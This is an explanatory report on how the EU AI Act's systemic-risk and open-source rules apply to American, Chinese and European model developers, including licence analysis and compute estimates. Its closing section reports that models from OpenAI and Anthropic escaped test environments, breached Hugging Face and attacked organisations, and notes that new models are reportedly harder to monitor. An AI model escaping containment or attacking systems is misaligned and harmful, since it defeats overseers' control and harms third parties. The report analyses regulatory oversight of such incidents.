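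The substitute limits are stricter, especially for smaller models. A firm that modifies the French model without knowing its training compute has a limit forty times lower than one that knows the figure. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 79 billion tokens. That is a serious project, but many more companies could manage it than a run of several trillion tokens. A firm that modifies a model can therefore become a provider because the original developer kept the training compute secret. A firm in this position should first check whether it can estimate the compute from the published number of parameters and tokens.

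Under the ordinary duties, a modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

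When a firm fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service and never holds the weights, the original provider may count as the one that modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and regards control of the weights as an important factor.

The one-third rule also leaves a small gap just above the threshold. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second firm's addition is below its limit of 3 × 10^24, and the first firm did not do the extra training. Neither firm would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model or find the modification significant despite its size.

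### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transition rule in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. The Commission counts every version from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever name the provider sells it under, so the 2027 deadline also applies to later versions from the same run.

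Suppose the American firm released a model in June 2025, trained it for another year with reinforcement learning, and launched the result under a new name in autumn 2026. The European Commission accepts that the 2027 deadline may still apply to such a release. If the firm had instead done a new pre-training run, the duties would have applied from the start. Customers usually cannot tell which a firm has done, and the Commission concedes that finding out may require non-public technical details.

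### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no date for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. The Commission's July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), does not mention one either, although it announced a list of more than 180 signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

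In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology outlet heise.

A European company that modifies a model without knowing the original's compute needs to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model, because the company's limit is a hundred times higher if it is. Without an official list of such models, the company has to ask the developer or guess.

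### How much depends on what firms declare

The law presumes systemic risk automatically, but firms supply nearly all the facts. A provider chooses how to estimate its own compute, decides whether it has to notify, and gathers the evidence if it wants an exception. It also knows better than anyone which of its releases come from the same pre-training run.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to check on providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the office evidently had some idea which providers these were, even without a public list. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the office now expects providers to have checked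 for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

The Commission has other sources of information. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can alert the AI Office to models that may belong in the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission, people who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

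These checks are probably enough for the largest developers. The American firm could hardly pass off a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP as one below 10^25, because outsiders can see how well it performs and often know roughly what hardware the firm has. Near the threshold, the Commission depends much more on the firm's honesty and care. If a provider forgets to count the compute it used to generate unpublished synthetic data, and so reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 1.2 × 10^25, no public estimate is precise enough to reveal the mistake. The AI Office would have to ask for the training records or hear about the mistake from someone who had seen them.

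## When open-source release lightens the duties and when it does not

The free licence did not lighten the duties of the Chinese firm in the opening example, because its model is over the threshold. The open-source exemption is narrow even below the threshold, and several well-known models that anyone can download do not qualify for it.

### What the exemption removes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt the provider of a qualifying model from writing technical documentation for the AI Office, preparing information for firms that build on the model and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing an authorised representative in the Union.

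Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires a representative to check that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. A French firm never needs a representative, so the exemption lightens a Chinese or American firm's duties somewhat more than a European one's.

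The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, and must cooperate with the Commission. This is because releasing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. For example, anyone can download the weights of Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about its pre-training or fine-tuning data.

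Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* contains the argument for dropping the other duties. Free models can contribute to research and economic growth, and they count as highly transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. A company that wants to build on such a model can examine it directly, so it depends less on documentation from the provider.

### The conditions

The European Commission sets conditions on the licence, on how the provider makes money, and on what it publishes. The licence has to give everyone four rights, and it fails if any one of them is missing:

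- **Access.** Anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users as a safety measure, but it may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The provider does not charge for use or restrict it through intellectual property rights. It may require users to give credit and to share the model on the same or comparable terms.
- **Modification.** Anyone can alter the model, again without payment or other restrictions.
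- **Distribution.** Anyone can pass the model on, altered or not, usually on condition that they credit the authors and keep the copyright notice.

Under the guidelines, a licence is also disqualified if, for example, it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids distribution, requires an additional licence once a product has more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses. The main exception is that a provider may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out a group of users. A licence could therefore probably forbid using the model to develop weapons, but it could not forbid competitors from using the model.

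A suitable licence is not enough if the provider monetises the model. The Commission counts all of these as monetisation:

- letting academics use the model free of charge while commercial or large-scale users pay
- making users buy support, training or maintenance before they can have the model
- offering the model only on the provider's own platform, where users pay or see paid advertisements
- collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data serves only the model's security and brings no financial gain

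A developer can sell a premium version, plug-ins or technical support alongside the free model without losing the lighter duties for open-source release, as long as the free model works without these optional extras. By the same reasoning, it should be able to sell access to its own hosted copy while others download the weights.

The Commission's guidelines are more lenient than the law's own explanatory text about services sold around a free model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page describes monetisation as including "the provision of technical support or other services", which, read literally, could exclude almost any company that runs a business around a free model from the open-source exemption. The guidelines are stricter on personal data, since the recital also allows data use that improves compatibility or interoperability. The recital does not count transactions between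 microenterprises as monetisation, nor the mere act of uploading a model to an open repository.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and information about usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means another company needs to integrate it. The conditions do not include publishing the training data or code.

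### Which licences pass

According to Mistral's announcement, the company released the base and fine-tuned versions of Large 3 under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under MIT. Both are standard software licences that allow commercial use, modification and redistribution, and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. Neither sets limits by revenue, number of users or region, so both meet the Act's licence condition for open-source models.

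A "modified MIT" licence may not qualify as open source under the Act. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code* reports that Mistral replaced Apache 2.0 with such a licence for Medium 3.5, which came out in April 2026. The new licence allows commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue", according to Mistral's model card. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms mentions user numbers but not revenue. Mistral's licence probably still fails, because a qualifying licence must grant its rights to anyone and this one withholds some from companies with large revenue.

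Mistral has since replaced Medium 3.5 with Large 4, whose weights it released on 29 October 2026. The licence for Large 4 has no revenue limit (Cornelißen 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). But a company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if it or an affiliate sells outsiders access to hosted models that those outsiders can largely control. Most other companies can use Large 4 much as they would a model under the plain MIT licence. The Large 4 licence still fails the open-source test, because the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include a requirement to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses.

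The Chinese developer Moonshot has also changed its terms. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. The Commission allows providers to require credit, so Kimi K2 probably passes, although one could argue that the requirement is a restriction triggered by scale. Cornelißen reports that for Kimi K3, Moonshot requires a separate agreement once a corporate group's revenue reaches $20 million, and that condition is enough to make K3 fail.

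Meta's Llama licences most clearly fail to qualify as open source under the Act. Under the licence for Llama 3.1, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The Commission gives almost exactly this limit as an example of a term that disqualifies a licence. Meta's terms for Llama 4 also withhold the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, though both may use products that other firms build on those models.

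| Model | Licence | Limits that matter here | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | None | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Very large products must display the model's name | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own terms | Separate agreement from $20 million in group revenue | No |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Exceptions for companies with large revenue | No |
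| Mistral Large 4 | Modified MIT | Separate licence for companies that sell model hosting | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own licence | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | No |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own licence | The same user limit, and no rights for EU companies | No |

A provider below the compute threshold that fails this test must prepare two sets of documents and perhaps appoint a representative. A developer that earns money by hosting its own model may accept those duties to stop cloud companies from selling the same model at a lower price. Above the threshold, the duties apply whatever the licence. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have qualified for the exemption even under an unmodified MIT licence.

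### The same model on either side of the threshold

The last sentence of Article 53(2) withdraws the exemption from systemic-risk models, and Article 54(6) has a similar exception. Lawmakers explained this only briefly, in Recital 104, which says that transparency and an open-source licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the provider of such a model from its obligations. Presumably they thought that publishing a model helps other people study it but does not make it less dangerous. A model that can help someone attack a power grid, for example, can do so whether or not its architecture is public.

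This exception restores only the three duties that the open-source exemption removes. The safety and security duties come from Article 55, which has no open-source exemption.

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it under the unmodified MIT license, and meets the other conditions. A second version uses 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares both with a paid model from the same country, assuming that the Commission has neither designated the smaller models nor accepted an argument that the larger ones are exceptions.

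| Duty | Paid model, just under | Free model, just under | Either model, just over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the Union | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation | No | No | Yes |
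| Risk assessment and mitigation | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The free model goes from two of these duties to ten, and the paid model from five to ten. The two training runs differ by 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4%. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 could do that much computation in about 17 hours at 40% utilisation. The difference is well inside the 30% margin the Commission allows for estimates, so a developer in this position may not know which column applies to it.

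A model can also cross the threshold late in a project. Mistral says it gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the public preview and the release of the weights. A similar stage could push a model from 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP to above the threshold. If the developer has already published an earlier version, people will have copies that the developer cannot update, although the Commission would treat both versions as the same model.

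### Systemic-risk duties after the weights are public

A firm that offers a model only through its own servers can see how people use it, change it quickly, or turn it off, while a firm that publishes the weights can do these things only for the copies it hosts itself. The Act makes no allowance for this difference, but the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice does to some extent.

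#### Monitoring and incident reports

Signatories promise to monitor their models for as long as they are on the market. Several of the methods the Code gives as examples don't require access to users' conversations, such as collecting feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A provider that also runs a chatbot on the model has to monitor the model there too.

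Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models. An open-source developer can do this by publishing the weights. But evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may have good reason not to publish. In that case, it would have to arrange access to that version separately.

Incident reporting is harder for the developer of an open model. An initial report is due within two days if the model has led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines might not know whom to tell, and the developer might learn of an incident months later from a newspaper. The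 Code therefore has signatories search media and police reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and tell downstream firms how to report them. A full report should include the inputs that led to the incident and an analysis of its causes. The developer of an open model will often have neither, and the Code lets it record that the information is missing.

#### Safeguards that users can remove

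Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the developer's filters, and further training can undo the refusals the developer trained into the model.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. These refusals help against someone who gives up when the model refuses, but the figure only describes the model as Mistral released it. A determined attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model until it complies.

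Under the Code, safeguards have to withstand such "fine-tuning attacks" well enough for the way the signatory distributes the model. The chapter lists the removal of guardrails as a source of systemic risk, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory that plans to publish its weights therefore has to consider whether the risk would be acceptable if someone removed the safeguards. If not, it could filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or keep the model on its own servers at first, both of which the Code gives as examples.

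Training a model not to refuse requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third at which the European Commission would normally treat the modifier as a new provider. The original developer would therefore usually remain the only firm with systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission excuses original providers from foreseeing how very large modifications change the risk, which suggests that they should foresee the effects of small ones.

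#### Correction and withdrawal

A signatory promises to restrict, withdraw or recall a released model as necessary if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. The Commission can demand the same under Article 93. The developer of an open model can stop new downloads from a public repository by deleting its copy there, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. The Code suggests changing the licence as one way to restrict a model, but Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so new terms would bind only those who take a later version.

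Mistral may already face a mild form of this problem. After the preview of Large 4, it observed that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, according to Cornelißen, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Companies that run the weights themselves will get the improvements only if they install the new versions. Most ordinary businesses probably will, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

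#### Security against theft

Open-source release lightens only the cybersecurity duty. Signatories have to protect a model's weights only until they publish them, because anyone can download them after that. Until then, the developer has to protect the model like any other, unless a more capable model is already available for download. Theft before release would matter because the developer might still decide, after its final tests, not to publish the weights.

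### Whether the carve-back penalises openness

Before the Act became law, EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AIAct*, a joint statement by commercial and non-profit organisations, warned that the proposals would create "impractical barriers" for people who contribute to open projects. The final exemption partly addresses this complaint, but it does not cover systemic-risk models.

For the largest models, the objection is that the same duties are harder for open-source developers to meet. A company that sells access to a hosted model already has logs, filters and paying customers, while a developer that gives its model away has less information about how people use it and perhaps less income to pay for evaluations. The carve-back also removes any advantage a free licence has under the Act, so a developer that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP might as well add a revenue limit or keep the weights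 private. Openness also has safety benefits, since researchers anywhere can test a public model without its developer's permission.

The usual reply is that a developer cannot take back weights once it has released them. If a hosted model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, its provider can block the dangerous requests the same day, but the developer of an open model cannot do this for copies that others have already downloaded. On this view, the developer of an open model needs a careful assessment before release even more than providers of hosted models do.

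This argument seems right for evaluation and risk assessment but weaker for the paperwork. Downstream firms can already find much of what they need in what the developer publishes, so a second document adds little. The technical documentation is easier to defend because it covers the training process, the tests and the energy used, which cannot be worked out from the weights.

The reply also assumes that the model can do something dangerous that other freely available models cannot. A model just over the threshold may be weaker than one that anybody could download a year ago, so a malicious user has little reason to choose it and its release adds little risk. The Code applies this reasoning to protection against theft, but the Act has no equivalent for the other duties, so the developer must meet all ten duties until the Commission agrees that the model is an exception.

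## Which American, Chinese and other non-European firms are covered

There is no official list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders have to rely on estimates to work out which firms owe these ten duties. Epoch AI lists 33 models, all public by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Of these, 26 come from developers headquartered in the United States, four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia.

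Mistral developed the two French models, and eleven developers outside Europe developed the other 31. For each of the eleven, the table lists the model with the highest compute estimate, excluding unfinished models and estimates that Epoch AI calls speculative.

| Developer | Country | Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Precision of estimate | Models on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
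| OpenAI | United States | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | 8 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low | 5 |
| xAI | United States | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | 2 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | 2 |
| Inflection | United States | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High | 2 |
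| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High | 1 |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High | 1 |
| Huawei | China | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High | 1 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low | 1 |

There is little doubt that xAI, Meta, Nvidia and ByteDance have models above the threshold, because their estimates are precise and at least 1.8 times the threshold. The estimates for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are rougher because those firms disclose less, and Epoch AI has no figure for eight of the OpenAI and Google entries. But each of the three firms has at least five models on the list, so it is very unlikely that all of any one firm's models are below the threshold.

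Inflection, Huawei and Aramco are so close to the threshold that a small error in estimating compute could change whether they are covered. Inflection announced that it used 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, and the legal presumption starts only above that figure. It reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI still lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it beat Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks.

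Some firms may be missing from the table. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believes are under the threshold but could not confidently rule out, including the video generators Kling and Seedance. It also could not examine models that their developers kept secret.

The list counts models, so it is a poor guide to how many firms are covered. OpenAI has twice as many entries as all the Chinese developers together. The Act may also cover fewer models than the list has entries, since the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 separately from GPT-4o but thinks o1 probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the two entries count as one model under the Act.

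### Changes since mid-2025

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had not added any later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the list is best read as a historical record.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's records trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Based on the trend, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If that projection is roughly right, about as many models now exceed ten times the threshold as exceeded the threshold itself in mid-2025. Most of them could still come from firms already in the table.

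The age of the list also matters legally because a transition rule covers older models. A firm whose only large model is one of the 33 may have no duties under Article 55 until August 2027. The duties apply to it today only if it has since released a model from a newer pre-training run. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models are subject to the rules now and to document their reasoning.

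Coverage also depends on whether a firm offers its model in Europe, which a compute estimate cannot show. If Aramco, the Saudi oil company, uses Metabrain only for its own work in Saudi Arabia, it has not placed the model on the Union market and is not a provider under the Act. The same is true of any Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers.

Meta is a less obvious case. The list includes its Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although Meta was still training it at the time. The terms for the other Llama 4 models withhold the licence from EU companies but still let Europeans use other firms' products built on the models, so Meta would probably have been Behemoth's provider in Europe if it had released the model on the same terms.

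American firms account for a larger share of models above 10^25 FLOP than of the field as a whole. Epoch AI also counts "large-scale" models, those above 10^23 FLOP, which is the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. By September 2025 it had counted 320 American models (a little over half of the total), 169 Chinese (about a quarter) and 45 from the EU. Above 10^25 FLOP, the American share in mid-2025 was 79% and the Chinese share 12%. The comparison is loose because not every large-scale model is general-purpose, but the heavier duties clearly apply to a more American set of models than the lighter ones do.

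### Chinese models on both sides of the threshold

The Chinese developers in the table are ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open-weight models have attracted much more attention abroad, are absent, and so is Alibaba. This is mostly because the training compute calculated for their models is below the threshold.

DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that unsettled stock markets in January 2025, builds on an earlier model called DeepSeek-V3. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), it has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

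6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a third of the threshold. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the same text. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 does not change the result. If later training made up 20% of the total, as in the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, R1 comes to 4.1 × 10^24.

The same formula gives the following figures for the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot have released since. They cover pre-training only.

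| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Over the threshold from 16.0 trillion | Depends on tokens |

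#### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, is just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. An online comparison of DeepSeek's models, also titled *DeepSeek V4*, lists 33 trillion tokens of training data. These figures imply 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute, 3% below the threshold.

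Post-training probably takes V4-Pro past the 10^25 threshold. The same comparison puts post-training for an earlier model, V3.2, at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and assumes a similar scale for V4. Adding 10% brings V4-Pro to 1.07 × 10^25. DeepSeek's abstract, reproduced on the page *DeepSeek V4*, gives only "more than 32T" tokens for the two V4 models, but even at 32 trillion the total would be 1.03 × 10^25.

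These sums are less certain than they look, because the simple formula can easily be wrong by more than 3%. DeepSeek's post-training adds further doubt. The company trained several specialist models with reinforcement learning, then had the final model produce its own answers and learn from the specialists' judgements of them. The Commission excludes the compute for a larger "parent" model in distillation, but the specialists are presumably no larger than V4-Pro, so it isn't clear whether their compute is also excluded or adds to the total.

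The Decoder reports that DeepSeek released preview versions of V4 under the MIT licence, which qualifies as open source under the Act. If V4-Pro is below the threshold and DeepSeek meets the other conditions, the firm owes a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. If V4-Pro is above the threshold, DeepSeek owes all ten duties and should have notified the Commission before releasing anything. No transition period applies, because DeepSeek trained the model from scratch and released it in 2026. The 30% margin for estimates would not protect DeepSeek if the true compute total was over the threshold.

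#### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base model on another 15 trillion tokens. K2.5's total therefore includes the compute used for K2 and reaches 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Two more rounds of the same size would bring the total above the 10^25 threshold, even though each round uses less than a third of that amount.

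In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and promised the full weights by 27 July 2026. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active parameters, so pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP at 16.0 trillion tokens. With exactly as much text as K2, pre-training would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, again just short of the threshold. With the 33 trillion tokens of V4-Pro, it would have used 2.1 × 10^25. K3 is probably covered, because developers seldom use less text than before to train a model with more than three times as many active parameters, and reinforcement learning adds more compute.

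Being over the threshold would add fewer duties for K3 than for V4-Pro. K3's licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption, so Moonshot must meet five of the ten duties even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP.

#### Alibaba

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, a dense model from 2024, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It would have reached the threshold with only 27% more training text. Alibaba may well have a covered model by now, but the estimate is too old to show whether its 2026 models reach the threshold. Their training compute depends mainly on how many parameters are active.

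#### Which models only designation could reach

Unless their developers train them much further, R1, V4-Flash, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen-2.5 72B will become systemic-risk models only if the Commission designates them. In 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons, for its article *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the AI Office could designate models based on capability. The firm thought the Commission was highly likely to consider DeepSeek for designation whether or not it met the threshold.

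That was a reasonable view in the months after R1 appeared. It is harder to defend today, because the most advanced models, which set the standard, have improved enormously. If a model trained with little compute comes close to them, the Commission has perhaps a year to designate it on capability before it falls behind. After that, the Commission would have to rely more on how many people use the model. There is no public list, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission designated R1 in that period.

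K3 is now the better candidate for designation, if it turns out to be below the threshold. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* places it very near the frontier at release. It was second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of knowledge work and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on another. These scores would make it hard for Moonshot to argue that K3 is an exception if it is over 10^25 FLOP, and would give the Commission good grounds to designate it if it is under. Whether K3 is over the threshold mainly affects when Moonshot's duties begin.

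### Who has signed the Code of Practice

A firm may have these duties and ignore them, so being covered is weak evidence that a firm carries them out. Signing the Code of Practice is some evidence, because signatories have at least promised to do so.

According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere, but no Chinese firms.

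xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. This is a surprising choice, because that chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI approved of the part that promotes safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

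Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reports that the company considered it too restrictive and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path". Both firms must still meet the obligations covered by the chapters they did not sign.

Of the eleven non-European developers in the table, four have promised to follow the safety chapter: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Together they have 21 of the 31 models. Meta has refused to sign, and Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed, which fits a count by models but not a count of the eleven developers. It may be counting only firms that now offer a systemic-risk model in Europe, and four signatories could easily be a majority of those.

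A firm can also sign the Code without having a systemic-risk model. Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, but neither has a model among the 33, and Epoch AI reviewed Microsoft's releases exhaustively. The safety chapter has no practical effect on a signatory without such a model.

### An audit of one public duty

Covered firms submit most of their compliance information to the AI Office in confidence, but they must publish a summary of training content, so outsiders can check whether it exists. Because this duty applies to all general-purpose models, the check helps show whether the law is reaching firms in general, not whether the systemic-risk rules are.

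In early August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab found 39 public summaries and believed that 20 more were missing, excluding models with the 2027 deadline (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Of the 38 they graded, most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Providers commonly named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. None identified the specific websites they had crawled themselves, although the official template asks for this.

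Only one of the summaries came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The researchers found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models. If DeepSeek has placed V4-Pro on the European market, it owes a summary whether the model used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.07 × 10^25.

Some of the missing summaries may exist. AI Accountability Lab found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and a Chinese firm's summary could be just as hard to find. But a summary was found for only one of at least seven providers, so poor website design probably isn't the main explanation.

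American firms' documentation was not always complete either. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary may be enough. The researchers still intend to treat such models separately in future because they consider both to pose systemic risk. They base this judgement on the models' size and abilities, and the Commission has not published its own.

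### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office can request information that outsiders cannot see. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that its first formal requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler dates these requests to 24 August 2026. The Commission did not name the companies. Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests may precede a formal investigation, but they do not mean that the Commission suspects the recipient of wrongdoing.

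The 30 recipients are an unreliable count of covered firms because they include providers without systemic-risk models and may omit some providers that have them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests had not gone to every provider. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives her reason, which was that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. The AI Office might therefore have sent no letter to a leading laboratory that it already knew well.

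OpenAI and Anthropic have since attracted much closer attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said the same month that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent both firms requests for information in October.

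In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the firms had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions closely follow the duties in Article 55, so the Commission evidently regards both firms as providers of systemic-risk models. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the replies.

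There is little doubt that the Act covers both firms, but it is unclear whether it covers the incidents, which took place in testing. Euronews reported in October that the incidents raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition excludes research models and prototypes before release, so OpenAI could be a covered provider for every model it sells in Europe and still have no obligations under the Act for an unreleased model that attacks a European company.

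There is a fair argument that the Act does cover such an escape, because the risk assessment under Article 55 extends to a model's development, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's life. If a firm later releases the model that escaped, or had already released a version from the same pre-training run, the escape is part of a covered model's history. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts had questioned whether the Act extends that far. The argument is weakest for a purely experimental model that never reaches the market in any form.

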